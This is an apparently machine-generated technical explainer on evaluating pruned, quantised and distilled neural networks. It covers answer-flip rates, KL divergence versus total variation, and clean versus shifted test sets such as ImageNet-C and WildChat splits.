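# Evaluating compressed and accelerated models on clean and shifted data

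## Compression, acceleration and the two kinds of test data

Model compression techniques reduce the memory or computation a trained neural network needs while keeping most of its ability. A neural network passes its input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, which are set during training. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 350 GiB, which is far too much for a phone or a robot.

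Engineers usually check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy on a standard test set with that of the uncompressed model it came from (the baseline model). If accuracy has barely changed, they treat the compression as harmless. This check can miss some of what compression does to a network. The survey *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists pruning, quantisation and distillation as the three most common compression methods.

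### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a network. The smallest part it can remove is a single weight, which it sets to zero. A simple rule removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda instead multiplies each weight's size by the strength of the signals that reach it, so it can keep a small weight that receives strong signals. Removing weights regardless of position can eliminate a large share of them with little loss of accuracy, but it scatters zeros irregularly through the matrix. The software then has to record the positions of the remaining weights, and chips designed for full matrices gain little speed. One compromise is the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which is regular enough for some graphics processors to exploit.

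Engineers can also remove larger units, such as the filters of an image network (small grids of weights that slide across the picture). This leaves a smaller, ordinary network that runs fast on the same hardware, but accuracy tends to fall sooner as more is removed.

Pruning can also remove whole layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its own contribution to its input: x(next) = x + f(x). If f(x) is small, deleting the layer changes little. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used this to decide what to cut in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. They measured the angle between the vector entering a block of layers and the vector leaving it, deleted the block with the smallest angle, connected the remaining layers, and then "healed" the network with a little further training on web text. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta,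 lost up to about half its layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, collapsed to the level of guessing. Models in the Qwen family reached that point at about 20%. But accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell with any amount of layer pruning, so an evaluator who had looked only at MMLU would have called the deleted layers nearly useless.

Healing is a mild form of retraining, which most pruning pipelines do after removing weights. Hoefler and colleagues report that retraining recovers significantly higher accuracy. But a pruned and retrained model differs from its baseline in both its missing weights and its extra training, and a test score cannot separate their effects.

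### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. The standard scheme, as Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, set it out, has two main ingredients: a bit width b, which fixes how many integers are available, and a scale s, the distance between neighbouring allowed values. In the symmetric version for signed numbers, a weight w becomes an integer q, and the network then works with the approximation ŵ:

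q = clamp(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)  and  ŵ = s × q

"Clamp" means that values outside the range move to its nearest end. With 4 bits, the integers run from −8 to 7. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (Gholami, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives a common choice of scale, the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(b−1) − 1. Here the divisor is 7, so the three weights 0.70, −0.32 and 0.04 give s = 0.10. The table also shows the effect of halving the scale.

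| Weight | Integer at s = 0.10 | Restored value | Integer at s = 0.05 | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.70 | 7 (clamped from 14) | 0.35 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.30 | −6 | −0.30 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 |

The larger scale rounds the smallest weight to zero, while the smaller scale keeps it nonzero but clips the largest weight to half its value. Every quantiser has to balance rounding error against clipping error in this way. Both kinds of error affect the weighted sum. If the inputs to these three weights are 1, 2 and 3, the original sum is 0.18 and the 4-bit version (s = 0.10) gives 0.10. Outliers increase the rounding error. A single weight of 2.10 in the same group would raise the scale to 0.30 and turn 0.70 into 0.60. Many methods therefore give each channel, or each small group of weights, its own scale.

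The example is round-to-nearest (RTN), the simplest method, and it needs no data. More elaborate methods choose the rounding so that each layer's output, rather than each weight, stays close to the original. They have to know what typical inputs to the layer look like, and for this they use calibration data: a small unlabelled sample, commonly 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (word pieces) for a language model. Several pruning methods use such a sample too. (Confidence calibration, which concerns whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, is unrelated.)

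Although calibration sets are small, the choice of examples can noticeably affect a compressed model's accuracy. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, drew ten calibration sets from one web-text corpus and pruned the same 7-billion-weight LLaMA model once with each. Accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. RTE is a small test, so some of that spread may be measurement noise, and the quantised models in the same study varied much less. Still, the result from a single pruned model is only one of a range that different calibration sets could produce.

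A quantised model has low-precision weights and may also have low-precision activations, the intermediate numbers that flow between layers. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Activations are harder to quantise than weights because they change with every input. Dynamic quantisation measures their range for each input, which is accurate but slow. Static quantisation fixes the range in advance from calibration inputs. An unusual input may then produce values outside that range, which the quantiser clips.

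Quantisation can also be done with or without retraining. Post-training quantisation rounds the finished network without training it further. Quantisation-aware training includes the rounding during training, so that the network learns weights that rounding harms less. An early paper on this approach, *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (2017), justified it on the grounds that rounding after training worked well enough for large models but made small ones significantly less accurate.

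Quantisation can be simulated or real. In simulated quantisation, the software rounds the values but does the arithmetic in ordinary floating point, so researchers can try many settings on a normal graphics processor. In real quantisation, the chip multiplies the low-bit integers themselves, which saves time and energy. Nagel and colleagues calculate that going from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. A simulation can therefore estimate accuracy but not speed. Even the accuracy estimate can be off, because some operations, such as adding two sets of numbers with different scales, are hard to imitate exactly. Many 4-bit language models store their weights in 4 bits, but the software converts them back to floating point before multiplying. Gholami and colleagues count this as simulated quantisation too, though it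 does save memory.

### Distillation, and speed without new weights

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as the correct labels. A teacher that gives a picture 70% "wolf" and 25% "dog" supplies more information than the label "wolf" alone. The student can start as an independent small network or as a pruned copy of the teacher. Either way, the result is a new network with its own training history, so we have less reason to expect it to match the teacher's answer on each item than we would for a copy of the teacher with lightly rounded weights.

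Engineers often combine these methods. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the order matters, because each step changes the network that the next step works on.

Other methods speed up inference (running a trained model) without changing the weights. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once. Cache compression shrinks the intermediate results that a language model stores for text it has already processed. Conditional computation skips different parts of the network for different inputs. Kernels are the low-level routines that carry out single operations on the chip, and faster ones do nominally the same arithmetic in a more efficient order.

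### Clean and shifted test data

A clean test set comes from the same source as the training data but contains only examples not used in training. Clean accuracy therefore estimates how well a model will do on new inputs of the same kind. A shifted test set differs from the training data in some systematic way.

The most controlled kind of shift is corruption. Researchers take clean test images and add noise, blur, fog or compression artefacts at several fixed severities. The correct answers stay the same, so any fall in accuracy comes from the degradation. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, used 15 corruptions at 5 severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of each test set. Of the 45 compressed models they built for the ten-class version of the task, 31 had an average corruption error no higher than the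 original's. Compression therefore does not always harm robustness, but many of these models had further training along the way. One compressed ResNet-50 (a standard image network) reached 92.67% on clean images where its baseline had 88%, and the training seems a likelier cause of this gain than the compression.

A new domain is a less tidy kind of shift, in which the categories stay the same but the photographs or text were produced under different conditions. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) used pictures of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, which were Amazon product photographs, webcam shots and images from a good digital camera. They trained on one source and tested on the others. Pruning a ResNet-152 from 58 million weights to 11 million lowered average accuracy on the training source from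 91.3% to 89.0%, a drop many engineers would accept, but on the other sources accuracy fell from 78.6% to 41.8%. Shen and colleagues say they retrained the pruned networks on the source domain "from scratch", so part of the loss may come from discarding what the baseline had retained from pretraining on a much larger image collection. Their 8-bit quantised networks, which were not retrained, lost only about 1.2 points on the new domains.

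The mix of inputs can also change while each kind of input stays the same. Suppose a baseline model is right on 95% of daytime images and 80% of night images, and its compressed version on 95% and 60%. If night images make up 5% of the test set, the two models score 94.25% and 93.25%, so compression seems to do little harm. If they make up half of what the camera records in use, the scores are 87.5% and 77.5%. For language models, the mix is often of tasks. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) used GPTQ to round the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits. The model's score went from 61.38 to 61.36 on MMLU and from 30.2 to 19.8 on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

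Adversarial inputs differ from shifts such as fog because an attacker deliberately searches for a small change to the input that makes the model fail, often by following the model's gradients (which show how the output responds to each part of the input). Shen and colleagues treat both as distribution shift, but their figures show why it is better to keep them apart. Under one strong attack, their uncompressed ResNet-18 scored 0% and its 8-bit version scored 87.9%. They attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which rounding hides the gradients that the attack needs. Such a result does not show how well either model handles webcam images or bad weather.

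### Good enough, or the same?

To decide whether a compressed model is good enough for a job, an evaluator needs to compare its clean and shifted accuracy with what the job requires and with the accuracy of other models of the same size. Comparing it with the baseline can mislead. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, an unpruned ResNet-18 with 11 million weights reached 68.8% on the new domains, while the large network pruned to that size reached 41.8%. The ResNet-18 was therefore the better choice for anyone with room for only 11 million weights.

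Or the question may be whether the compressed model can replace the baseline without anyone noticing. A hospital may have validated the old model, or other software may depend on its particular behaviour. The two models must then agree item by item, which equal accuracy does not guarantee. If each is right on 90% of a test, the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong can make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of it. Each such item is an answer flip, and flips in opposite directions cancel in the average. Gholami and colleagues regard distance from the original as acceptable in itself, provided that the quantised model performs well. That view is sensible for a new product, but it omits the item-by-item agreement that a silent replacement needs.

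Agreement has the practical advantage of not requiring labels. An evaluator can run both models on unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting and count how often they differ, but would need labels to tell which model was right.

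## How a compressed model can keep its accuracy and change its answers

Accuracy is a net figure, because answer flips in opposite directions cancel. If a compressed model loses L of its baseline's right answers and gains G new ones on a test of N items,

change in accuracy = (G − L) / N  and  answer-flip rate = (G + L) / N

In an invented example, a baseline model correctly answers 630 of 1,000 questions with four options each. After compression, the model changes its answer on 32 of those 630 questions and on 49 of the other 370. Of those 49 new answers, 24 happen to be correct.

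| | Baseline right (630) | Baseline wrong (370) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after compression | 598 | 321 |
| Changed to the correct option | – | 24 |
| Changed to a wrong option | 32 | 25 |

Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, from 63.0% to 62.2%. But 56 items have flipped, seven times the net change of 8. The 25 moves from one wrong option to another do not count as answer flips, since the item was wrong before and after. With them included, 81 answers changed. (Whether 32 losses against 24 gains could be chance is a matter for a significance test.)

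Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced answer flips as a measure for compressed language models. They compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with 6 to 70 billion weights, to versions from six quantisation schemes on seven tasks. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the baseline and never fell by more than 2.87, but flips reached 13.6%. That maximum came from an 8-bit Llama2-7b on MMLU, where accuracy also fell by 2.36 points, so the newly correct and newly wrong answers only partly cancelled out. They cancelled out completely for a 4-bit version of the same model on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where accuracy did not change but 6.1% of the items flipped. The invented example above is close to their 4-bit Llama2-70b on MMLU, which started at 63.17%, lost 0.78 points and flipped 5.65% of its items.

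The GPTQ scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations never flipped more than 1.5% of the items in these tests, so flip rates distinguished it from schemes that looked equally harmless by accuracy. Pruning also produced flips. When Dutta and colleagues removed the last layers of Llama2-13b one by one, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly from the start, even while accuracy had hardly changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with open answers, an 8-bit version of a Cohere model scored 69.522%, the same as its baseline, but 12.4% of the problems flipped.

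### Why wrong answers change more easily

It seems odd at first that losses and gains nearly balance. A baseline usually has more right answers than wrong ones, and a wrong answer that changes can still be wrong. If right and wrong answers in the invented example changed at the same rate, about 51 of the 81 changed answers would originally have been right and 30 wrong. If each of those 30 had a one-in-three chance of becoming right, about 10 would, and accuracy would fall by 4.1 points instead of 0.8.

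Dutta and colleagues explain the difference through the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. Compression changes all the probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap the top two options when the margin is small. Models tend to have smaller margins when they are wrong. Llama2-70b had an average margin of 0.758 on the MMLU questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. After 4-bit quantisation, it changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. In most other combinations of model and compression scheme, wrong answers changed at least about twice as often as right ones. When a wrong answer changes, it becomes correct more than a third of the time, because the remaining options are not equally likely and the correct one is often the runner-up.

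Losses and gains balance when

(right answers) × (share that change) ≈ (wrong answers) × (share that change) × (chance of landing on the correct option)

In the example, the left side is 32 and the right side is 24. This balance isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the baseline's accuracy, the number of options per item and the strength of the compression.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) reports both balanced and lopsided gains and losses in compressed reward models, which score other models' answers so that a developer can select the best ones or train on them. Its main test has 2,985 pairs, each with a better and a worse response, so every changed decision is an answer flip. After a reward model with 1 billion weights was quantised to 4 bits in the NF4 format, it got 60 pairs wrong that it had previously got right, and 59 right that it had previously got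 wrong. Its accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, although 4% of its decisions changed. A smaller model with round-to-nearest weights lost 258 correct decisions and gained 110, so the damage was clear from accuracy alone.

These experiments also allow a more exact account of margins. Suppose that compression adds a random error to each margin m, and that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. A decision flips when the error points the wrong way and exceeds the margin, so

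P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of one σ then flips 16% of the time, one with two σ flips 2.3% of the time, and one with three σ about 0.1%. In all 30 combinations of scoring model and quantiser that Shewale and colleagues examined this way, between 89% and 100% of the flips had margins below two σ. The bell curve itself fits less well. It predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, typically by 20–45%, and far too few for one language model that they used as a judge (23.6% predicted, 37.6% observed). A simple ranking by margin identified the decisions most likely to flip just as well as the full formula did. Their evidence is strong for margins and weak for the bell curve.

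Margins help explain why compression affects small models more. After NF4 quantisation, 24.9% of a 0.6-billion-weight reward model's decisions had margins within two σ, against 7.0% for the 8-billion-weight model of the same family. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that 86% to 100% of flips, depending on the compressed version, occurred on the 16.3% of test questions where one baseline gave its first choice a probability below 0.7. A large margin doesn't rule out a flip, however, as one 4-bit version changed the answers to 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the baseline was at least 90% confident.

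### What perplexity can miss

Developers of language models often report perplexity next to accuracy. It measures how well a model predicts a piece of real text. At each position, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and then computes

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(actual token) )

over all T positions. Lower is better. This is an average too, and changes in it can cancel. Suppose a text has two tokens and the baseline gives each a probability of 0.4. The perplexity is 2.5. If compression turns these into 0.2 and 0.8, their product is still 0.16 and the perplexity is still 2.5, although the model may now rank some other token first at the position where the probability halved.

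Dutta and colleagues plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a Wikipedia text under four quantisation schemes and found that the changes were roughly symmetric around zero. To show that symmetric changes can leave perplexity unchanged, they added random noise directly to the log-probabilities of a Llama 2 model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, but with the strongest noise, the share of tokens that the model would have predicted correctly fell from 61.3% to 21.5%.

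The demonstration exaggerates the problem. Adding independent noise to every log-probability means the probabilities no longer add up to one, and rescaling them to fix this would raise the perplexity. Dutta and colleagues offer the noise only as an analogy for compression. Perplexity normally worsens when a model is badly damaged, but it is unreliable in milder cases, where some tokens become more likely and others less.

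### Measuring the distance from the baseline

A more direct approach is to compare the two models' full sets of probabilities. Write p for the baseline's probabilities at position t and q for the compressed model's. Both models receive the same preceding text, even where one of them would have continued it differently, because otherwise the texts would drift apart and the positions would no longer correspond. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, uses three measures, each averaged over T positions, with v running over all tokens in the vocabulary:

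KL divergence = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) × log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) )

total variation = (1/T) Σ_t ½ Σ_v | p_t(v) − q_t(v) |

token-flip rate = share of positions at which p_t and q_t rank different tokens first

KL divergence depends on the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each token, and has no upper limit. Total variation depends on the difference between those probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. A total variation of 0.25 means that a quarter of the probability would have to move from some tokens to others to turn one distribution into the other. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation.

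Two invented positions with a three-token vocabulary show how the measures differ.

| Position | Baseline | Compressed | KL divergence | Total variation | Token flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.08 | yes |
| Near-certain | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.14, 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.08 | no |

The same amount of probability moves at both positions, but the top token changes only at the close call. KL divergence is more than twice as large at the near-certain position, where a rare token became more than twice as likely. Almeida Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the margin. The close call has a margin of 0.10, so a change there requires a total variation of at least 0.05, compared with at least 0.42 at the near-certain position.

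Token flips differ from answer flips in that they can be identified from two models and a text, without a correct answer. A solution to a mathematics problem can contain several token flips, such as "so" for "therefore", and still reach the same number, but a single token flip can also make the solution wrong. In a multiple-choice test where the model replies with a letter, a change from one wrong letter to another is a token flip but not an answer flip, because both answers are wrong.

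Qamar and colleagues found that compression can change a model's output probabilities substantially while changing few of its answers. They compressed five language models in several formats and measured total variation at the token immediately after each question, but scored the answers by the likelihood of each complete option. For one 4-bit model on PIQA, total variation was 0.560, yet only 4.84% of the answers flipped and accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.7%. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the small model Gemma-2B answered "true" to everything before and after compression, so no answers flipped, down to 2 bits, although total variation rose to 0.270. On a set of questions about cause and effect, the same model always gave the negative answer before compression but almost always gave the positive answer in one 4-bit format. This flipped 98.73% of the answers, while accuracy went from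 50.1% to 48.9%.

Compression can also shift the scores of models that take images as input, even when few of their answers change. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers to questions about images, but could still move the yes/no scores towards those the model produces when an average image input replaces the real picture.

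### Why token flips grow with the square root of KL divergence

A report may give KL divergence but not the number of tokens that changed. For mild compression, a short argument yields a rule that connects the two.

Suppose compression shifts the scores behind the probabilities by a small amount, typically about ε. The gap between the top two tokens then shifts by an amount proportional to ε. A token flips if the gap closes, which can happen only where the gap was already smaller than the shift. If small gaps are spread fairly evenly, the number of positions where this can happen is proportional to ε, and so is the token-flip rate.

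KL divergence grows more slowly at first. Take two tokens with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40 and move 0.01 from the likelier to the other. The likelier token contributes about +0.010 to the sum and the other about −0.010, since whatever one loses the other gains. Only a small remainder survives, 0.00021. Move 0.02 instead and the remainder is 0.00082, about four times as much. KL divergence is thus proportional to ε², and ε to its square root:

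token-flip rate ≈ κ × √KL

where κ is a constant for a given model and a given kind of text. To halve the number of flips, a developer has to cut KL divergence to a quarter. Almeida Felicio found this in Gemma 3 models that Google had trained with quantisation in mind. Compared with rounding the ordinary models afterwards, the extra training brought KL divergence down to between 0.29 and 0.57 of its former value, but flips only to between 0.55 and 0.77. Someone who read only the KL figures would overestimate the improvement.

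The rule holds up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which covers 8- to 5-bit models and most 4-bit models under simple rounding. Above that, the square root underestimates the number of flips. At 2 bits, where 94–100% of the tokens flip, the rule fails altogether.

### From distance to changed tokens

Almeida Felicio tested these relations on 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. The alterations used nine families of methods, including round-to-nearest, GPTQ, several kinds of pruning, layer removal, cache compression and random noise on the weights. The texts included mathematics problems, exam questions and Wikipedia articles. Nearly all the compression was simulated.

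For any one model on any one kind of text, all nine families lay close to a single square-root curve. But κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts, so the same KL divergence could mean four times as many changed tokens in one report as in another. Most of the variation arises because the rule takes the square root after averaging KL divergence over the tokens. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text one token in a hundred has a KL divergence of 1 and the rest have 0. Both texts average 0.01, so the rule predicts the same number of flips for each. But the average of the per-token square roots is 0.1 for the even text and 0.01 for the uneven one, so the even text should have far more flips. Ordinary prose is closer to the even text, while mathematics problems resemble the uneven one because most of their tokens are near-certain and a few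 account for the divergence.

Total variation grows in proportion to ε at each token, so it needs no square root. Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of token flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.04 therefore corresponds to a change in roughly 4% of the tokens.

No theorem requires the ratio of flips to total variation to be near one. Almeida Felicio's proof about margins would allow several times as many flips as compressed models produce. If only two tokens competed and small gaps between them were spread evenly, the ratio would be exactly one. In real text, narrow gaps are more common than that, which raises the ratio. Other tokens also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio by adding to total variation without causing flips. These two effects happen to nearly cancel.

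The difference matters when comparing two published figures. Almeida Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the smaller reported distance. Across different models and texts, KL divergence misordered 10.8% of pairs and total variation misordered 1.3%. For copies of the same model on the same text, KL divergence misordered only 0.2%, so it is still a sound way to rank compression methods within one experiment.

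For the hardest test, which used code, Almeida Felicio wrote down five predictions for eight of the models before generating a new set of Python programs. The square-root exponent and the ratio of flips to total variation matched her predictions for all eight. She had allowed the ratio to range from 0.76 to 1.29, and the results lay between 0.98 and 1.05. The three other predictions concerned the details of KL divergence, and each failed for at least half the models. In particular, the nine families no longer followed a single curve, because two pruning methods produced noticeably more flips on code than the other methods did at the same KL divergence.

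Total variation also had failures on code when she tested three models from outside the original 19. She had set a lower limit of 0.99 for the ratio in advance, but it fell to 0.905 for Mistral-Nemo and to 0.987, just below the limit, for Granite. The test also included 38 released checkpoints and versions running on real low-precision kernels, and 37 of them stayed within the expected range. When she used one kind of text to predict flips on another, total variation was off by 10–16% and KL divergence by 34–53%. Total variation is the better guide across reports, but an evaluator who can run both models on the relevant texts should count the flips.

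### What margins predict for shifted data

If answers change mostly where margins are small, shifted inputs should produce more changes, because fog in a photograph or a question on an unfamiliar subject may narrow the baseline's margin. Suppose that 10% of the items in a clean test have a margin of one σ and the rest have three σ. The bell-curve formula then gives a flip rate of 1.7%. If a shift raises the share of one-σ margins to 40%, the rate rises to 6.4%, even though the compression error has not grown.

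The current evidence for this claim comes more from hard inputs than from shifted ones. Dutta and colleagues found that one 4-bit scheme flipped 5.7–10.9% of the items on MMLU and 3.8–6.7% on the easier PIQA. Shewale and colleagues found flip rates of 12–13% on deliberately misleading pairs and in the low single digits on easy chat. A shifted test set is not the same as a hard one, so the claim remains a prediction that the experiments on corrupted images and unfamiliar tasks could confirm or refute.

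Margins may not shrink on shifted data, because networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs. Shewale and colleagues had another model write persuasive but wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and the margins between these and the correct solutions were wider than in their main test. The compression error may also grow on unusual inputs, for example when activations fall outside the range that static quantisation fixed in advance. Flips would then increase regardless of the margins.

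Even if the prediction holds, accuracy need not fall faster on shifted data. If the baseline makes more mistakes on that data, compression has more wrong answers that it can correct by chance. On the problems with persuasive wrong solutions, four smaller reward models lost 146 correct decisions and gained 54 under round-to-nearest. NF4 had the opposite effect on a different model family, which lost 13 and gained 41.

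### Agreement with the baseline is not quality

A compressed model may differ from its baseline because it is better. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, make this objection precise by separating the number of flips V from the share f of them that are gains:

score = baseline score + V × (2f − 1) / N

In the 1,000-item example, V is 56 and f is 24/56, or 0.43, which gives the loss of 0.8 points. If f is one half, any number of flips leaves the score unchanged.

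Nikolić and colleagues scored 28 quantised versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a programming model, on tests of coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. Across all versions, those with larger KL divergence tended to score lower (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 is a perfect inverse order). Among the versions closest to the baseline, which are the ones people usually choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. In this group, KL divergence still rose with the number of flips but was poor at predicting their direction. Perplexity and the share of matching top tokens did no better. Nikolić and colleagues set the group's boundary where the correlation stopped being significant, so the lack of a clear relation is partly a result of how they chose the group. The scores within the group are also close together, and noise in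 the tests could hide a weak relation. Even so, someone choosing between two good 4-bit versions has little reason to prefer the one with slightly lower KL divergence if only correct answers matter.

Almeida Felicio matched two pruned copies of the same Gemma model so that they had the same KL divergence on mathematics problems and nearly the same token-flip rate. The copy pruned by removing its smallest weights scored 33.3 points below the baseline, while the copy pruned with Wanda scored 4.8 points above it.

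Dutta and colleagues reply that compression is meant to reproduce a model, not improve it, and that flips are a warning of damage that multiple-choice accuracy misses. They had GPT-4 grade free-form answers to 80 two-part questions. The 16-bit Llama2-70b scored 7.43 out of 10 and its quantised versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23, although their MMLU accuracy was within a percentage point of the original's. They also read the answers and found ignored instructions and new factual errors. But the version that scored 7.23, 8-bit GPTQ, had flipped only 0.26% of the MMLU items, so a gap of 0.2 may be within the grading noise. Some smaller models also scored higher after compression. Dutta and colleagues accept that flips are only a warning and may not lead to visible harm.

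The harm depends on how the output is used. Shewale and colleagues used the reward model with 60 losses and 59 gains to choose the best of 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, once at full precision and once in 4 bits. The two versions chose different solutions for 50.3% of the problems, partly because many candidates had tied scores, but the final answers differed for only 4.5%. A user who needs only the final answer would hardly notice the compression, but a developer who trains another model on the chosen solutions would be using different text for about half the problems.

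## Shifted test sets and the scores computed on them

To test whether compression changes more answers on shifted inputs than on clean ones, an evaluator needs a test set with a known shift and a score that separates the shift's effect from the model's general quality. Researchers developed most of these tests and scores for uncompressed image models, and some need adjusting before an evaluator can use them to compare a compressed model with its baseline.

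### Corrupted copies of clean images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) describes ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities to every validation image in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10-C, the ten-class test set that Da Silva and colleagues used, applies the same idea to the small images of CIFAR-10.

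| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Where possible, the programs vary the damage between images, so that no two have the same fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG damage. An evaluator who generates the noise afresh without this compression is running a slightly different test.

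Severity levels are comparable only within one type of corruption, so fog and noise at severity 3 are not equally strong. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to object detection, in which a model has to find and name every object in an image, and measured how much each corruption altered the pixels. The detector kept slightly more of its performance under corruptions that altered the pixels more (a correlation of 0.45). Fog changes the whole image but leaves local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes only a few pixels but does drastic damage.

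Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a picture slides, tilts or brightens a little at a time. The score is how often the model's top answer changes from one frame to the next. A ResNet-18's answer changed 15.6% of the time as the picture gradually changed size. Compression causes similar changes in a model's answers, but by altering the model rather than the input.

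### Photographs nobody altered

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test uses unmodified images. One example is ImageNetV2, which researchers built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. People classify its images about as accurately as ImageNet's, but models do worse, so bad labels or unrecognizable images are unlikely to explain the drop. Another example is ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Only 113 of its categories also occur in ImageNet, so a comparable clean score has to come from those same categories.

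ImageNet-A consists of downloaded, labelled photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for more accurate models each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The selection method and this trend make the scores of compressed models hard to interpret. If the baseline is the ResNet-50 used for selection, it gets every image wrong, so its compressed copy cannot score lower. With a more accurate baseline, a compressed copy that follows the general trend would lose at least 16 points on ImageNet-A for a two-point loss on clean data, and might seem fragile when it is only slightly less accurate.

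Test sets selected this way can also become outdated quickly. Taori and colleagues mention Swag, a similarly filtered set of questions about everyday situations. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and a newer one scored 86% two months later.

Changes in weather and time of day are shifts that matter in practice for driving, and BDD100K labels both in its 100,000 driving videos. Michaelis and colleagues trained a standard detector on daytime frames, and its average precision (a detection score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms) fell from 30.0 by day to 21.5 at night. In a separate experiment, a detector trained on clear weather scored 27.8 in clear weather and 27.6 in rain. Many of the "rainy" pictures show only a wet road, so the small drop does not show that the detector can handle rain. *Robustness in Compressed Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Cygert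 and Czyżewski, 2021) tests pruned detectors by day and by night on another driving collection, EuroCity Persons.

Naturally shifted test sets are closer to real use than synthetically corrupted ones, but their images are not paired with clean versions. Each foggy image in ImageNet-C has a clean original, whereas a street scene shot at night may differ from daytime scenes in traffic and the number of pedestrians as well as in light.

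Evidence is mixed on whether corruption tests predict results on natural data. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between how far models exceeded expectations on corrupted images and how far they did so on ImageNetV2. Michaelis and colleagues had more encouraging results when they added stylised copies to the training images (the same scenes repainted with the textures of paintings). Their detector then did better on artificial corruptions and also in snow, in fog and at night. But when they trained on stylised images alone, the detector kept a much larger share of its performance under artificial corruption and a slightly smaller share at night. A good corruption score is therefore weak evidence about performance in natural conditions, and testing a detector for night driving requires night images.

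### Splits of real user prompts

For a deployed language model, the shift often comes from its users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies this with WildChat, a collection of a million queries sent to OpenAI models. Its framework, LENS, divides the English prompts in three ways: into 12 periods between April 2023 and May 2024, into eight user groups based on how early people started and how many prompts they sent per day, and into nine places, such as California and Tokyo. Pairing training data from one group with test prompts from another gives 192 splits.

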